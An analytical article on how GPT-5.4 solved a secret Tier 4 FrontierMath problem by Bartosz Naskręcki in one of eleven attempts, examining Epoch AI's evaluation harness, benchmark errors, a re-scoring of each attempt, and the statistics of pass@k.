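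These papers help explain why he could write a problem that needs several specialised ideas in succession. A solver would need to know about special classes of surfaces and curves, derive equations correctly, and keep exact track of exceptional cases. AI models also had a poor reputation in this area. The mathematician Daniel Litt, a FrontierMath contributor, said in an interview with Epoch AI that the models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, compared with fields such as optimisation.

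### The argument that succeeded

The successful attempt received all seven points in Naskręcki's analysis, one for each step of the official solution, but it did not simply reproduce his proof. In remarks quoted by Garry's List, he said the model had found a "very nice pattern" linking the problem's arithmetic to its geometry, and credited it with "one very nice summation trick". According to the site, the trick let the model extrapolate a way to the solution without the most advanced machinery.

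A solution can earn full marks for the steps while using a lighter method, because the steps specify what a solver has to find but not how to find it. A solver can recognise that an object belongs to a special class by applying a general theory, or by computing small cases and noticing that they behave like known members of the class. All eleven attempts included experiments on small cases. The word "extrapolate" suggests that the successful attempt relied on a pattern in such data at some point, but the word is the site's, and there is no public record of how much of the pattern the model proved.

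Mathematicians in this field also avoid advanced theory when they can. In the paper on triples, Kazalicki and Naskręcki's main proof of the total for the three-dimensional object uses étale cohomology, an advanced theory that extracts point counts from the geometry of a shape. In a remark, they outline a much shorter proof for odd primes that does without it. This proof uses explicit formulas that match nearly all points of the object with points of ordinary three-dimensional space, where counting is easy. They then only have to count the points the formulas miss on both sides, with some help from a computer.

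Naskręcki wrote on X that only one run reached a "critical conclusion" that made the entire solution possible. In his report, he identifies global cancellation as the bottleneck, so this conclusion may well have been S7. The summation trick may be the same idea, since S7 simplifies the final sum, but he has not publicly said so.

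## How the model was run and its answer checked

Epoch AI publishes the prompt it gives every model on FrontierMath, along with the limits on each attempt. Anyone can also read the logs of earlier models working on the public sample problems.

### The prompt and the tools

In the prompt, Epoch AI tells the model that it will be solving a challenging mathematics question and describes its tools, limits and scoring. It also advises the model to plan first, summarise its main findings from time to time, and check that the answer meets every requirement before submitting it. The prompt ends with the problem and the type of answer expected, so GPT-5.4 presumably knew that the answer was a whole number.

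The model has one tool for running Python programs and another for submitting its answer. The Python tool keeps nothing from one use to the next, so to reuse a function from an earlier program, the model has to write it out again, which uses tokens. Each program can run for up to 30 seconds on an ordinary 2025 computer, and the tool returns only what the program prints.

Thirty seconds is enough for experiments on small cases. A short program can count the points on the 20 elliptic curves over the field with 5 elements almost instantly. Over the field with 1,000,003 elements, the same program would have to check about 10¹⁸ combinations of a, b and x, which would take more than 30 years at a billion per second. So a model can use brute force to look for patterns and test ideas, but it needs mathematics to solve a large case.

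Besides Python's standard library, the model can use eight packages, including galois (for finite fields), gmpy2 (for very large whole numbers) and SymPy (for algebra). The list does not include PARI/GP or SageMath, which have built-in commands for counting points on elliptic curves, so a model that needs these counts may have to write its own program. The prompt also does not mention web search, although Naskręcki wrote that the model had access to the internet.

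### Submitting a program

The model submits its answer as a Python function that takes no input and returns the answer. The total for the non-singular elliptic curves can serve as an example. The argument with twists that gave 120 points over the field with 5 elements gives p³ − p for any prime p from 5 upwards. If a problem asked for the total when p is 1,000,003, a model could submit this:

```
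def answer():
    p = 1000003
    return p**3 - p
```

Epoch AI's software then runs the function, again with a 30-second limit, and compares the result, 1,000,009,000,026,000,024, with the answer key. Some problems have answers that can be written in several ways, such as algebraic expressions. For these, a script checks that the submission agrees with the known solution, as Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson explained in *FrontierMath* (2024).

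The function in the example does almost no computation, but a model can also submit a program that carries out a long calculation. The answer may then be correct even if the model never obtained the number itself. By Naskręcki's count, six of the eleven attempts at his problem, including the correct one, submitted an algorithm. The other five submitted a specific value, either an estimate or zero.

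### The limits in March 2026

Each attempt has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens. Once the model has used 660,000, Epoch AI forces it to submit an answer in its next message, so that it is less likely to reach the limit without one. All eleven attempts at Naskręcki's problem ended with a submission, so none of the ten failures came from running out of tokens before answering.

The limit used to be much lower, at 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports a trial of a limit ten times higher on the easier tiers. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% with the old limit, which it exceeded on 3% of the problems, and 29% with the higher limit, which it never exceeded. Epoch AI raised the limit for all models on 13 November 2025.

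The higher limit almost certainly applied to GPT-5.4. None of the later entries in Epoch AI's list of changes, the last from 23 January 2026, alters the token budget, and the second version of the benchmark, released in June, has the same limits. Epoch AI's note on GPT-5.4 does not give the settings, but nothing suggests that Epoch AI departed from its usual procedure. In January, it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because the model kept timing out in the harness, and it labelled the result as a manual run. The GPT-5.4 (xhigh) results have no such label.

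This change may have made the success possible. Naskręcki estimates that each attempt used roughly 100,000 reasoning tokens or more. The problem, the programs' output and the model's other text also count towards the limit. Under the October 2025 rules, the correct attempt would probably have ended before GPT-5.4 had an answer, or the model would have had to submit one early.

### Why there were eleven attempts

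Epoch AI normally runs a model once on each problem. One such run, plus the ten that Epoch AI added to get a pass@10 score, would account for Naskręcki's eleven attempts. The ordinary run may also be the source of the 27.1% (13 of 48 problems) that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI has run FrontierMath without Epoch AI's involvement in the past.

The successful attempt may not have been the last one run. Naskręcki labelled it "Final", and Garry's List accordingly wrote that "Run 11 proved him wrong", but Epoch AI says only that the success came in one of the ten additional runs. If there was an ordinary run before those ten, it must be one of Naskręcki's ten failures, and he may have put the correct attempt last. The order doesn't affect the result, because every attempt started from scratch, but describing a breakthrough on the eleventh try wrongly suggests that the model was learning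 from its failures.

A pass@10 score requires ten runs on every problem, whatever happens in the first few, so Epoch AI did not simply keep trying until the model succeeded.

Naskręcki estimated that the eleven attempts used between 5 and 15 million tokens altogether, according to Garry's List. The top of that range is more than the harness allows:

| Basis | Tokens per attempt | Total for eleven |
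|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens in Naskręcki's report | about 100,000 or more | about 1.1 million or more |
| Low end of his estimate | 455,000 | 5 million |
| Point of forced submission | 660,000 | 7.3 million |
| Hard limit | 1,000,000 | 11 million |
| High end of his estimate | 1,364,000 | 15 million |

The estimate is rough, and a true figure between 5 and about 7 million would fit both his range and the limits. It would also fit his remark that the model's reasoning became more compressed and less rigorous as the budget ran down. That change would be odd if the attempts had stopped at around 100,000 tokens, with most of the budget left.

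The figure of 100,000 could still be right for the reasoning alone. Each time a model uses a tool, it normally receives the conversation so far as new input, so the same text can count many times. If a model wrote 100,000 tokens in ten equal rounds and reread all its earlier text each time, it would read 450,000 tokens. That would bring the attempt to 550,000 tokens and eleven such attempts to about 6 million. Epoch AI does not explain in the prompt whether repeated text counts, so this is only one way to reconcile the figures.

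### "Our best guess"

In the successful attempt, GPT-5.4 described its answer as "our best guess" and wrote that it was not fully confident. It expressed similar doubts in the ten failed attempts. Naskręcki gives several reasons for these doubts, the first being that the model could not run its code at the size given in the problem during the session.

This is a little puzzling. Epoch AI's software must have run the submitted function at full size, because otherwise it would have had no correct number to compare with the key. The function had 30 seconds to finish on the same sort of computer that runs the model's experiments. A program that could finish within that limit should normally have been able to finish in the Python tool too.

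GPT-5.4 may have reached 660,000 tokens, after which it could submit an answer but not test it. It may have had a slow program for most of the attempt and found a faster one near the end, perhaps thanks to the cancellation that simplifies the final sum. Or Naskręcki's remark may describe the attempts in general and not apply fully to the successful one. He and Epoch AI have not published enough to decide between these explanations.

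A model that cannot run its program at full size can still test it on small cases. With the elliptic curves, it could compare p³ − p with a brute-force count for p = 5, 7 and 11. Both methods give 120, 336 and 1,320. These matches would support the formula but not prove it for p = 1,000,003, since a pattern can hold for several small cases and then break. Naskręcki also found that small cases occasionally gave unusual results, which made the model doubt its whole approach.

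The answer GPT-5.4 called "our best guess" came from a method and a program, but the model had not confirmed that the program gave the right answer for the case in question. The answer key confirmed it. If the problem had been open, there would have been no answer key, and someone would have had to prove that the method was correct or calculate the number another way.

### Who has checked the solution

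Naskręcki is the only person who has publicly judged the reasoning. He called it "good mathematics written in a nice way", and added that it would need to be made more readable by typesetting it like an ordinary mathematical paper. He has not said whether he checked every step or how much the model proved.

Epoch AI had reported problem authors' opinions of solutions before. Besides the reviews by Ono and Pantone, its January 2026 note says that the number theorist Dan Romik was impressed by the solution to his problem. An author can notice, as Pantone did, when a model has reached the right number by an unintended route.

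Neither Naskręcki nor Epoch AI has reported that a second specialist read the solution. There is no published proof, and neither mentions a proof that a computer can check. Even a proof in Lean is reliable only if someone has stated the problem correctly in Lean, as Epoch AI pointed out when it announced its benchmark of Erdős problems. Checking the solution to Naskręcki's problem this way would require translating the definitions of all the objects involved, then getting a complete proof from GPT-5.4 or another source.

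Despite the secrecy, Epoch AI could show the transcript to another specialist under a non-disclosure agreement like the one the problem writers signed. If the submitted program works for other sizes, Naskręcki could also run it on several of them and compare the results with those from his own method. He has not said whether he has done this.

Another possible check is to give the model a different version of the problem. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and Epoch AI reported that the model solved that too. A second success makes it less likely that the first depended on a lucky assumption. Epoch AI mentions no such follow-up for Naskręcki's problem in its note on GPT-5.4.

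### Errors in FrontierMath

All of this assumes that Naskręcki's answer is correct and that his problem asks what he meant it to ask. FrontierMath has turned out to contain far more errors than Epoch AI first thought:

| Date | What Epoch AI reported | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | errors found in second reviews of a random sample | about 5% |
| October 2025 | known errors not yet corrected, Tiers 1–3 | 2% |
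| May 2026 | fatal errors flagged by an AI-assisted review | about a third |
| June 2026 | problems corrected or removed | 42% |

The first estimate of the benchmark's error rate, 1 in 20, dates from its launch, before Tier 4 existed. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that this rate was comparable to those of other major benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI used a cautious error rate of 10% for Tiers 1 to 3 when it estimated how many problems were out of reach for models.

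In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In the first, the grading software was wrong. Epoch AI corrected it, regraded the stored answers, and gave a point to five versions of OpenAI's models that had solved the problem. In the second, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI corrected it and gave the new version to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its high setting solved it.

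Epoch AI corrected one of the public sample problems at the same time. Several models had been answering 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as printed but not for the one the author intended. A strong model can fail a misworded problem like this because it reads the statement carefully.

Four months later, on 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these findings were valid. People then reviewed the problems before the corrected version came out in June. Across all four tiers, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which together made up 38% of the tier's 50 problems.

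Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. A small slip can make a problem useless when the answer has to be exact. If the word "non-singular" were missing from the elliptic curve question, for example, a solver who correctly answered the question as printed would submit 150 instead of 120 and get no credit.

Epoch AI did not name these 19 problems, so Naskręcki's may be one of them. He said it would stay in the benchmark, but that was three months before the new version. A Tier 4 problem chosen at random would have about a 62% chance of being left unchanged by the audit, a 24% chance of being corrected and a 14% chance of being removed. Naskręcki's problem differs from a random one because a model had already reached the same answer as he had.

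### What a match says about the answer key

Mistakes in an answer key usually make models look worse. If the author's large number is wrong, a model gains a point only by arriving at the same wrong number, and a model that solves the problem correctly fails. This happened with the January faults, and it fits the higher scores across the board after the June corrections.

By a rough calculation, the match makes it much less likely that Naskręcki's answer is wrong. Suppose that chance was 38% before the test, which is probably too pessimistic because some of the 19 faults in Tier 4 may have been in the wording or the grading software. If his answer is right, GPT-5.4 would find it in about one attempt in eleven, judging by its record. If his answer is wrong, suppose the model would make the same mistake once in 1,000 attempts. After one match, the chance that his answer is wrong falls to about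 0.7%. If the model would make the same mistake once in 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 6%.

Ordinary slips in a long calculation would lead to the same large integer much less often than once in 1,000 attempts. The more serious possibility is that Naskręcki and the model misunderstood the same point. For example, two people adding up the points on elliptic curves could easily both forget the points at infinity. In Naskręcki's problem, a shared misunderstanding is most plausible in the sixth step, where the solver decides which cases satisfy the constraints. It is less likely elsewhere, since the model avoided the most advanced methods and so did not simply repeat his calculation.

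The attempt that worked through all seven steps arrived at Naskręcki's answer. The three numerical estimates in the failed attempts were all higher than his answer by a similar margin, but this doesn't show that he missed some of the objects. The estimates came from extrapolating small cases, and they disagree with one another, so at most one of them could be exactly right. If anything, they support the rough size of his answer.

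The argument depends on GPT-5.4 having worked out the number itself. If it had seen the answer key, it could have copied a wrong answer. If it had not, there is good reason to trust Naskręcki's answer, even though many other problems in the benchmark had faults. His problem may still have been one of the twelve that Epoch AI corrected in June, but if so, Epoch AI probably corrected the wording or the grading rather than the number.

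## What the model did in each of the eleven attempts

Naskręcki's seven-page report on the attempts draws on Epoch AI's reports on the solutions. Epoch AI approved the text, presumably to make sure it kept the problem secret. Several of the averages are wrong, so Epoch AI can't have checked the arithmetic very closely.

In the X post that Garry's List reproduced, Naskręcki called the document a semi-automatic summary and a very basic overview. He did not explain how he and Claude Code divided the work, so some of the judgements that follow may be Claude Code's. Nobody has published a second marking of the transcripts.

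### The score of each attempt

Naskręcki scored each attempt from 0 to 7. The official solution has seven steps, S1 to S7, and an attempt earns one point for each step it found fully and half a point for each it found partly. The table shows the points for each step. "Total" is their sum, and "Printed" is the score in his report.

| Attempt | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 | Total | Printed | Submitted |
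|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | estimate |
| 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | zero |
| 3 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 3.5 | 2.5 | zero |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 4 | 3 | program |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 4 | 3 | program |
| 6 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | program |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | program |
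| 8 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | estimate |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | program |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | estimate |
| Final | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | program (correct) |

Under the stated rule of half a point per partial discovery, every failed attempt totals half a point or a full point more than its printed score. The printed scores all match if a partial discovery is worth a quarter of a point and the total is rounded up to the nearest half. Attempt 7, for example, has three full and three partial discoveries, which makes 3.75, and its printed score is 4. Claude Code may have calculated the scores this way. The discrepancy changes the averages but not the ranking of the attempts.

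The weakest attempts were 2, 8 and 10, in which GPT-5.4 got partway into the first two steps and no further. Attempt 8 also had the shortest transcript, at 1,909 lines, while the longest had 3,235. In attempt 1, the model also partly recognised the special class of objects (S3).

Attempts 4, 5 and 6 were much better and nearly identical. In each, the model had at least part of each step through S6 and entirely missed only the cancellation in S7. In attempt 7, it also fully worked out which cases satisfy the problem's constraints. Attempt 9, the best of the failures, had four complete steps and two partial ones.

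Attempt 3 fits neither group. It is the only failed attempt with any part of S7, but it lacks the counting formula (S5), and the model submitted zero as its answer.

### The shared opening

All eleven attempts began in much the same way. According to Naskręcki, GPT-5.4 spent the first 20 to 30% of its tokens on three tasks:

- It recognised an algebraic structure and computed a key quantity.
- It ran brute-force experiments on small cases.
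- It worked out how two natural ways of counting the solutions are related.

He does not say what the two ways of counting were. For elliptic curves, the two ways could be to count every equation separately and to count equations that differ only by a change of coordinates as one curve.

The attempts shared no memory, so their agreement shows that the model regularly starts this way by itself. Naskręcki concludes that these tasks are well within what it can do reliably. The scores support the slightly weaker conclusion that the model could always start on the structure of the problem but often did not finish even the early steps. It fully found S1 in only five of the eleven attempts and S2 in seven.

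He also divides each attempt's tokens into five activities: algebraic manipulation, experiments on small cases, geometric reasoning, developing an algorithm, and deliberation, which includes planning and expressing doubt. In the six attempts that ended with a program, GPT-5.4 used roughly 30 to 40% of its tokens on the algorithm. In the other attempts, it used roughly 25 to 30% on deliberation.

### Five strategies

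After the shared opening, the attempts diverged. Naskręcki identifies five broad strategies, and most attempts used more than one:

| Strategy | Attempts that used it |
|---|---|
| Express the count with tools from analytic number theory, which applies calculus to whole numbers | 5 |
| Recognise that the object breaks up into a product of simpler parts | 7 |
| Use the number of free parameters to limit what the invariants can be | 5 |
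| Extrapolate from small cases | 3 |
| Sort the auxiliary objects by type to find which ones satisfy the constraints | 5 |

The argument from free parameters is probably the least familiar. K3 surfaces are one example, though the secret problem may not involve them. If a family of these surfaces actually varies with one free parameter, a typical member can have at most 19 independent curves that simplify the 22 quantities behind its point count. So a solver learns something about the point counts just by counting parameters.

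Naskręcki considers the official solution closest to a combination of breaking up the object and sorting the auxiliary objects. He writes that attempts 4, 7 and 9 all used this combination along with at least one more strategy, but his table lists only two strategies for attempt 7. He also counts seven attempts that used sorting when he discusses S6, but the table lists only five.

One of his conclusions is that "depth beats breadth". He contrasts attempts 2, 8 and 10, which he describes as exploring many strategies superficially, with attempts 4, 5, 7 and 9, which went deeply into two or three. But by his own figures, the weak group tried fewer strategies on average than the strong one, 1.3 against 2.8. The 1.3 should be 1.7, since the table gives those attempts one, two and two strategies, but that is still below 2.8.

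All eleven attempts show the same pattern:

| Strategies used | Attempts | Mean printed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 9, Final | 4.4 |

If anything, breadth was correlated with success. The conclusion could still hold if a strategy counts as "used" only when the model pursued it seriously, since an attempt that briefly tried half a dozen ideas might then count as using one. But the table would then measure depth, and there would be no measure of breadth to compare it with.

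Using more strategies did not necessarily cause better results. An attempt that gets further has more opportunities to use another strategy. For example, a model can sort auxiliary objects only once it has some. The table therefore does not show whether a model should concentrate on a few ideas or try many.

### Where the attempts got stuck

Adding up the columns of the score table gives the results for each step:

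| Step | Fully found | Partly found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, lower-dimensional structure | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| S2, key invariant | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| S3, special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| S4, auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| S5, counting formula | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| S6, constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| S7, global cancellation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Naskręcki calls the change after S2 a "phase transition" from surface-level analysis to deep structural insight. The number of full discoveries falls from seven at S2 to one at S3. But eight attempts found at least part of S3, and six to eight found at least part of each of S4, S5 and S6. So in most attempts the model noticed that the objects were special without fully establishing how.

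If partial discoveries count, the sharpest drop comes at the end, from seven attempts that found some part of S6 to two that found some part of S7. This drop supports Naskręcki's view that S7 was the bottleneck better than the count of full discoveries does, because S3 and S5 also appear in full only in the successful attempt.

The model discovered the cancellation in its eleventh attempt, which also started from scratch and had no help. He adds that the model "fails to discover" the cancellation independently, but this is true only of the other ten attempts.

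Each of the seven steps is worth one point, but they are not equally difficult. S1 may have taken a few minutes' thought, while S7 may have taken the best idea in the whole solution. An attempt with 5 points had most of the steps but was not necessarily five-sevenths of the way to an answer. The attempts also did not always follow the order of the steps. In attempt 7 the model fully worked out the constraints while its auxiliary objects were still incomplete, and in attempt 3 it had part of the last step but none of the counting formula.

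### Six programs, three estimates and two zeros

Six of the submitted functions calculated an answer, three returned an estimate extrapolated from small cases, and two returned zero. Naskręcki does not say what was wrong with the five failed programs. All five lack S7 and have only part of S3 and S5, so they may have used an incorrect formula. Some may also have exceeded the time limit.

He lists attempt 10, with an error of 6.4%, as the closest wrong answer. If that comparison includes the failed programs, they were all further off than attempt 10's estimate, even though attempt 10 had barely begun the official solution. This is quite possible, because a program that mistakenly includes a large class of objects can be off by a factor of two even if its reasoning is mostly right. A rough extrapolation can be within a few per cent of the answer with little understanding of the problem.

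The three estimates, from attempts 1, 8 and 10, were 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.4% too high. Naskręcki suspected that the model had miscounted the objects. The score table is consistent with this, since none of these attempts reached S6.

The three estimates agree to within about 0.4%, but they share a mistake, and averaging them would leave an error of 6.6%. Someone without the answer key could easily take them for independent confirmations of roughly the right value. Agreement between attempts is good evidence only if they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, and eleven runs of the same model with the same opening are fairly likely to do so.

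In the two attempts that gave zero, the model took a vanishing part of the answer to mean that no objects satisfied the conditions. The same mistake gives 0 instead of 120 for the twenty elliptic curves. In attempt 3, the model may have reached zero by noticing part of the real cancellation and taking it too far, but this does not explain attempt 2, in which it had found no part of S7. The model does not seem to have proved in either attempt that there was nothing to count, since Naskręcki describes zero as a conjectured answer.

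### The averages, recalculated

Several averages in Naskręcki's report do not follow from his tables. The middle column below uses his printed scores, and the last column uses the totals that his scoring rule gives.

| Mean score | In his report | From the printed scores | From the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten attempts | 2.2 | 22 ÷ 10 = 2.2 | 29 ÷ 10 = 2.9 |
| All eleven attempts | 2.68 | 29 ÷ 11 = 2.64 | 36 ÷ 11 = 3.27 |
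| Six attempts with a program | 3.4 | 24 ÷ 6 = 4.0 | 28 ÷ 6 = 4.7 |
| Five attempts without one | 0.6 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0 | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 |
| Ratio of these two means | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Two attempts that submitted zero | 0.5 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 4.5 ÷ 2 = 2.25 |

Most of the errors are easy to trace. The mean of 3.4 covers only the five failed programs (17 ÷ 5), although the report includes the successful attempt in that group. The mean of 0.6 covers four of the five attempts without a program (2.5 ÷ 4) and leaves out attempt 3. The mean for the zeros also leaves out attempt 3, so it is just the score of attempt 2. A mean of 2.68 would require the eleven printed scores to add up to 29.5, but they add up to 29.

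Leaving out the successful attempt can be reasonable, because a score of 7 has a large effect on an average of six scores. Without it, the average for attempts with a program was still 3.4 times as high as for the others by the printed scores, or 2.6 times by the scoring rule. Leaving out attempt 3 is harder to justify, because it had the best score of any attempt without a program, and omitting it makes programming look more important than it was.

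Still, only one of the eleven attempts got the correct answer, and only that attempt received a full score. But the failed attempts did somewhat better than the report's headline average suggests, and the factor of 5.7 is not reliable enough to quote.

### Did writing a program help?

Naskręcki suggests that writing code, even incorrect code, makes the model reason more rigorously about the structure of the problem. This is plausible because a program needs an exact rule for which objects to include and what number to assign to each, whereas a model can write several pages of prose without specifying either. The model can also run the program on small cases and compare the results with a brute-force count.

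A model may also need to understand a good deal before it has anything to program. With the elliptic curves, for example, brute force is too slow for a large field, so the useful program evaluates p³ − p, and the model needs to know the formula to write it.

The score table fits this second explanation very well. GPT-5.4 found at least part of the counting formula in all six attempts that ended with a program, and none of it in the other five. A program would calculate this formula, so having some version of it and submitting a program are almost the same thing. Submitting a program also accounts for a little of the difference in scores, since it automatically earns at least half a point for S5.

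Attempts 3 and 6 have the same score, though only attempt 6 ended with a program, so the model could get about as far through the official solution with or without one. It ran small experiments in code in all eleven attempts, but it tried to develop an algorithm for the full problem in only some of them.

The transcripts might show whether the formula or the program came first. If the model usually wrote down the formula and then programmed it, the program was mainly a result of progress. The programming helped if the model found the formula while repairing a program that gave wrong values for small cases. An experiment would give better evidence, because the present comparison has eleven attempts, all on one problem, and the model chose for itself when to program. Epoch AI could run the model many times with an instruction to begin an algorithm early, and many times without it.

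### Doubt about right and wrong answers alike

Naskręcki concludes that GPT-5.4's "self-calibration is poor", because it doubted its answer in every attempt, including the correct one.

Calibration usually has a slightly different meaning, in which a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days for which she gives a 10% chance of rain. In a place where it rains one day in ten, she could achieve this by saying "10%" every morning. Her forecasts would be accurate on average, but nobody could use them to tell which days were more likely to be rainy.

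The model's doubts have the same weakness, because it sounded no more confident about its one correct answer than about the ten wrong ones. Doubt was still the right attitude in nearly every case. Language models more often sound too sure of themselves, particularly on hard questions.

Some doubt was reasonable even in the successful attempt. One of the causes Naskręcki lists is that errors accumulate over a long argument. If a solver is 90% sure of each of seven independent steps, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 70% per step, it is about 8%.

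Naskręcki does not quantify the doubts, and he quotes remarks only from the successful attempt. His summary may leave out differences of tone in the transcripts. Asking the model for a confidence percentage with each answer would have made the comparison more exact.

Someone with the eleven answers and no key would have had great difficulty choosing the right one. The model's stated confidence would not have helped. Nor would agreement between answers, since three estimates were close to each other but all wrong, and the model had submitted zero twice. The best clue would have been in the reasoning, because only one attempt had all seven steps, but only a specialist who more or less knew the solution already would have recognised this.

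### Was it a last-mile problem?

On his page for the report, Naskręcki calls the attempts "a striking illustration of the last-mile problem in AI mathematical reasoning". He means that the model finds most of the solution but cannot complete it. In the report he goes further and writes that in every attempt the model found substantial fragments but could not assemble them.

This description fits attempts 4 to 7 and attempt 9 fairly well, since each had at least part of six steps. It fits attempts 2, 8 and 10 less well, since they had only parts of the first two steps and the model was still far from the final stage.

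It is also not clear that assembly was the main difficulty. Suppose someone had collected the best version of each step from the ten failed attempts:

| Step | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 9 alone | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Best of all ten failures | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 5.5 |

Combined, the ten unsuccessful attempts would score only half a point more than attempt 9 alone, for the part of the cancellation that appeared in attempt 3. Steps S3, S5 and S7 would still be incomplete. Only the successful attempt contained full versions of these steps, so it did more than join pieces the model had found in other attempts.

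Naskręcki makes both points but doesn't quite reconcile them. He writes that the model can produce the right framework and then fail to turn it into a verified calculation, which sounds like a problem of execution. But he also describes the cancellation as a qualitatively different type of insight, and in his post on X he attributes the success to one critical conclusion. Better checking should help if the difficulty was execution, but if the model was missing an idea, checking can reveal that an answer is wrong and still may not supply the idea.

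He proposes two remedies. One is to give the model tools to verify its work, such as by running code and receiving feedback, which GPT-5.4 could already do in a basic way with its Python tool. The other is to give it access to earlier successful attempts, which might help with related problems but would nearly give away the answer on the same problem.

A system from later in the spring offers some evidence about checking. *AI co-mathematician* describes a team of AI agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that explores several lines of investigation in parallel and must put its work through cycles of review. Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4, and it solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had solved nine (19%).

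That is a large improvement without a new base model, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently contribute to many solutions that it did not complete by itself. But the system also had its own tools and no limit on tokens or calls to the model. Some of the improvement may have come from the review cycles and some from more computation, and it is not possible to tell from the totals how much came from each.

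The last-mile claim also applies only to models from the time it was made. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached about 90% on Tier 4 by the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, gives that model's score as 98%. Epoch AI revised the tier in June, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from March. But a model that usually found the outline of a solution and then failed to finish it could not score 98% without a great many tries at each problem. GPT-5.4 often failed in this way on Naskręcki's problem, but within about six months the best models were finishing nearly all the problems in the tier.

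## What one success in eleven attempts shows

One success in eleven attempts is a rate of 9.1%. The attempts were independent, so this estimate doesn't depend on which one succeeded, though some press accounts report that GPT-5.4 succeeded on its eleventh. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, any particular sequence of one success and ten failures has probability p(1 − p)¹⁰.

### How uncertain the 9.1% is

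Eleven attempts are too few to measure p closely. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval, which leaves out values of p that would make the result very surprising, runs from about 0.2% to 41%. At the lower limit, 0.23%, the chance of one or more successes in eleven attempts would be 2.5%. At the upper limit, 41.3%, the chance of one success or none would also be 2.5%.

The usual textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives a lower limit below zero here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated benchmark results and found that intervals from this formula are usually far too narrow when there are few data points. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

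| Method | 95% interval for one success in eleven |
|---|---|
| Textbook formula | −7.9% to 26.1% |
| Exact | 0.2% to 41.3% |
| Wilson | 1.6% to 37.7% |
| Bayesian, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 2.1% to 38.5% |

The range is wide enough to make a large practical difference:

| True rate | Chance of at least one success in eleven attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a success |
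|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 2.5% | about 1,300 |
| 2% | 20% | 149 |
| 9.1% | 65% | 32 |
| 41% | 99.7% | 6 |

Even if the true rate is 9.1%, a repeat of all eleven attempts would have a 35% chance of producing no successes. Garry's List reasonably calls the result part of a "fragile frontier" rather than something the model can do on demand.

The one success is still informative because the answer is so hard to guess. By contrast, someone guessing at random on a four-option question would have a 96% chance of being right at least once in eleven tries. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that counting problems solved at least once is informative only if random guesses score about zero.

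### From one attempt to ten

The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by making more than k attempts and averaging over every way of choosing k of them. If c of the n attempts succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of choices that contain no success.

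For Naskręcki's problem, n is 11 and c is 1, so the fraction is (11 − k)/11 and the estimate is k/11. For k = 10, there are eleven ways to choose ten attempts, each leaving out a different one. Only one of these leaves out the success, so the estimated pass@10 is 10/11, or about 91%.

A different calculation gives a much lower figure. If each attempt has a 1/11 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (10/11)¹⁰, or about 61%.

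The 61% would be correct if the true success rate, p, were 1/11, but 1/11 is only an estimate. Chen and colleagues showed that using an estimated rate here gives a biased result. The bias is downward because pass@10 rises steeply when p is small and then levels off, so an underestimate of p lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

Suppose the true rate really is 1/11, so that the true pass@10 is 61%. The two methods would then give these results:

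| Successes in eleven attempts | How often this happens | Chen and colleagues' formula | Using the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 91% | 61% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 100% | 87% or more |
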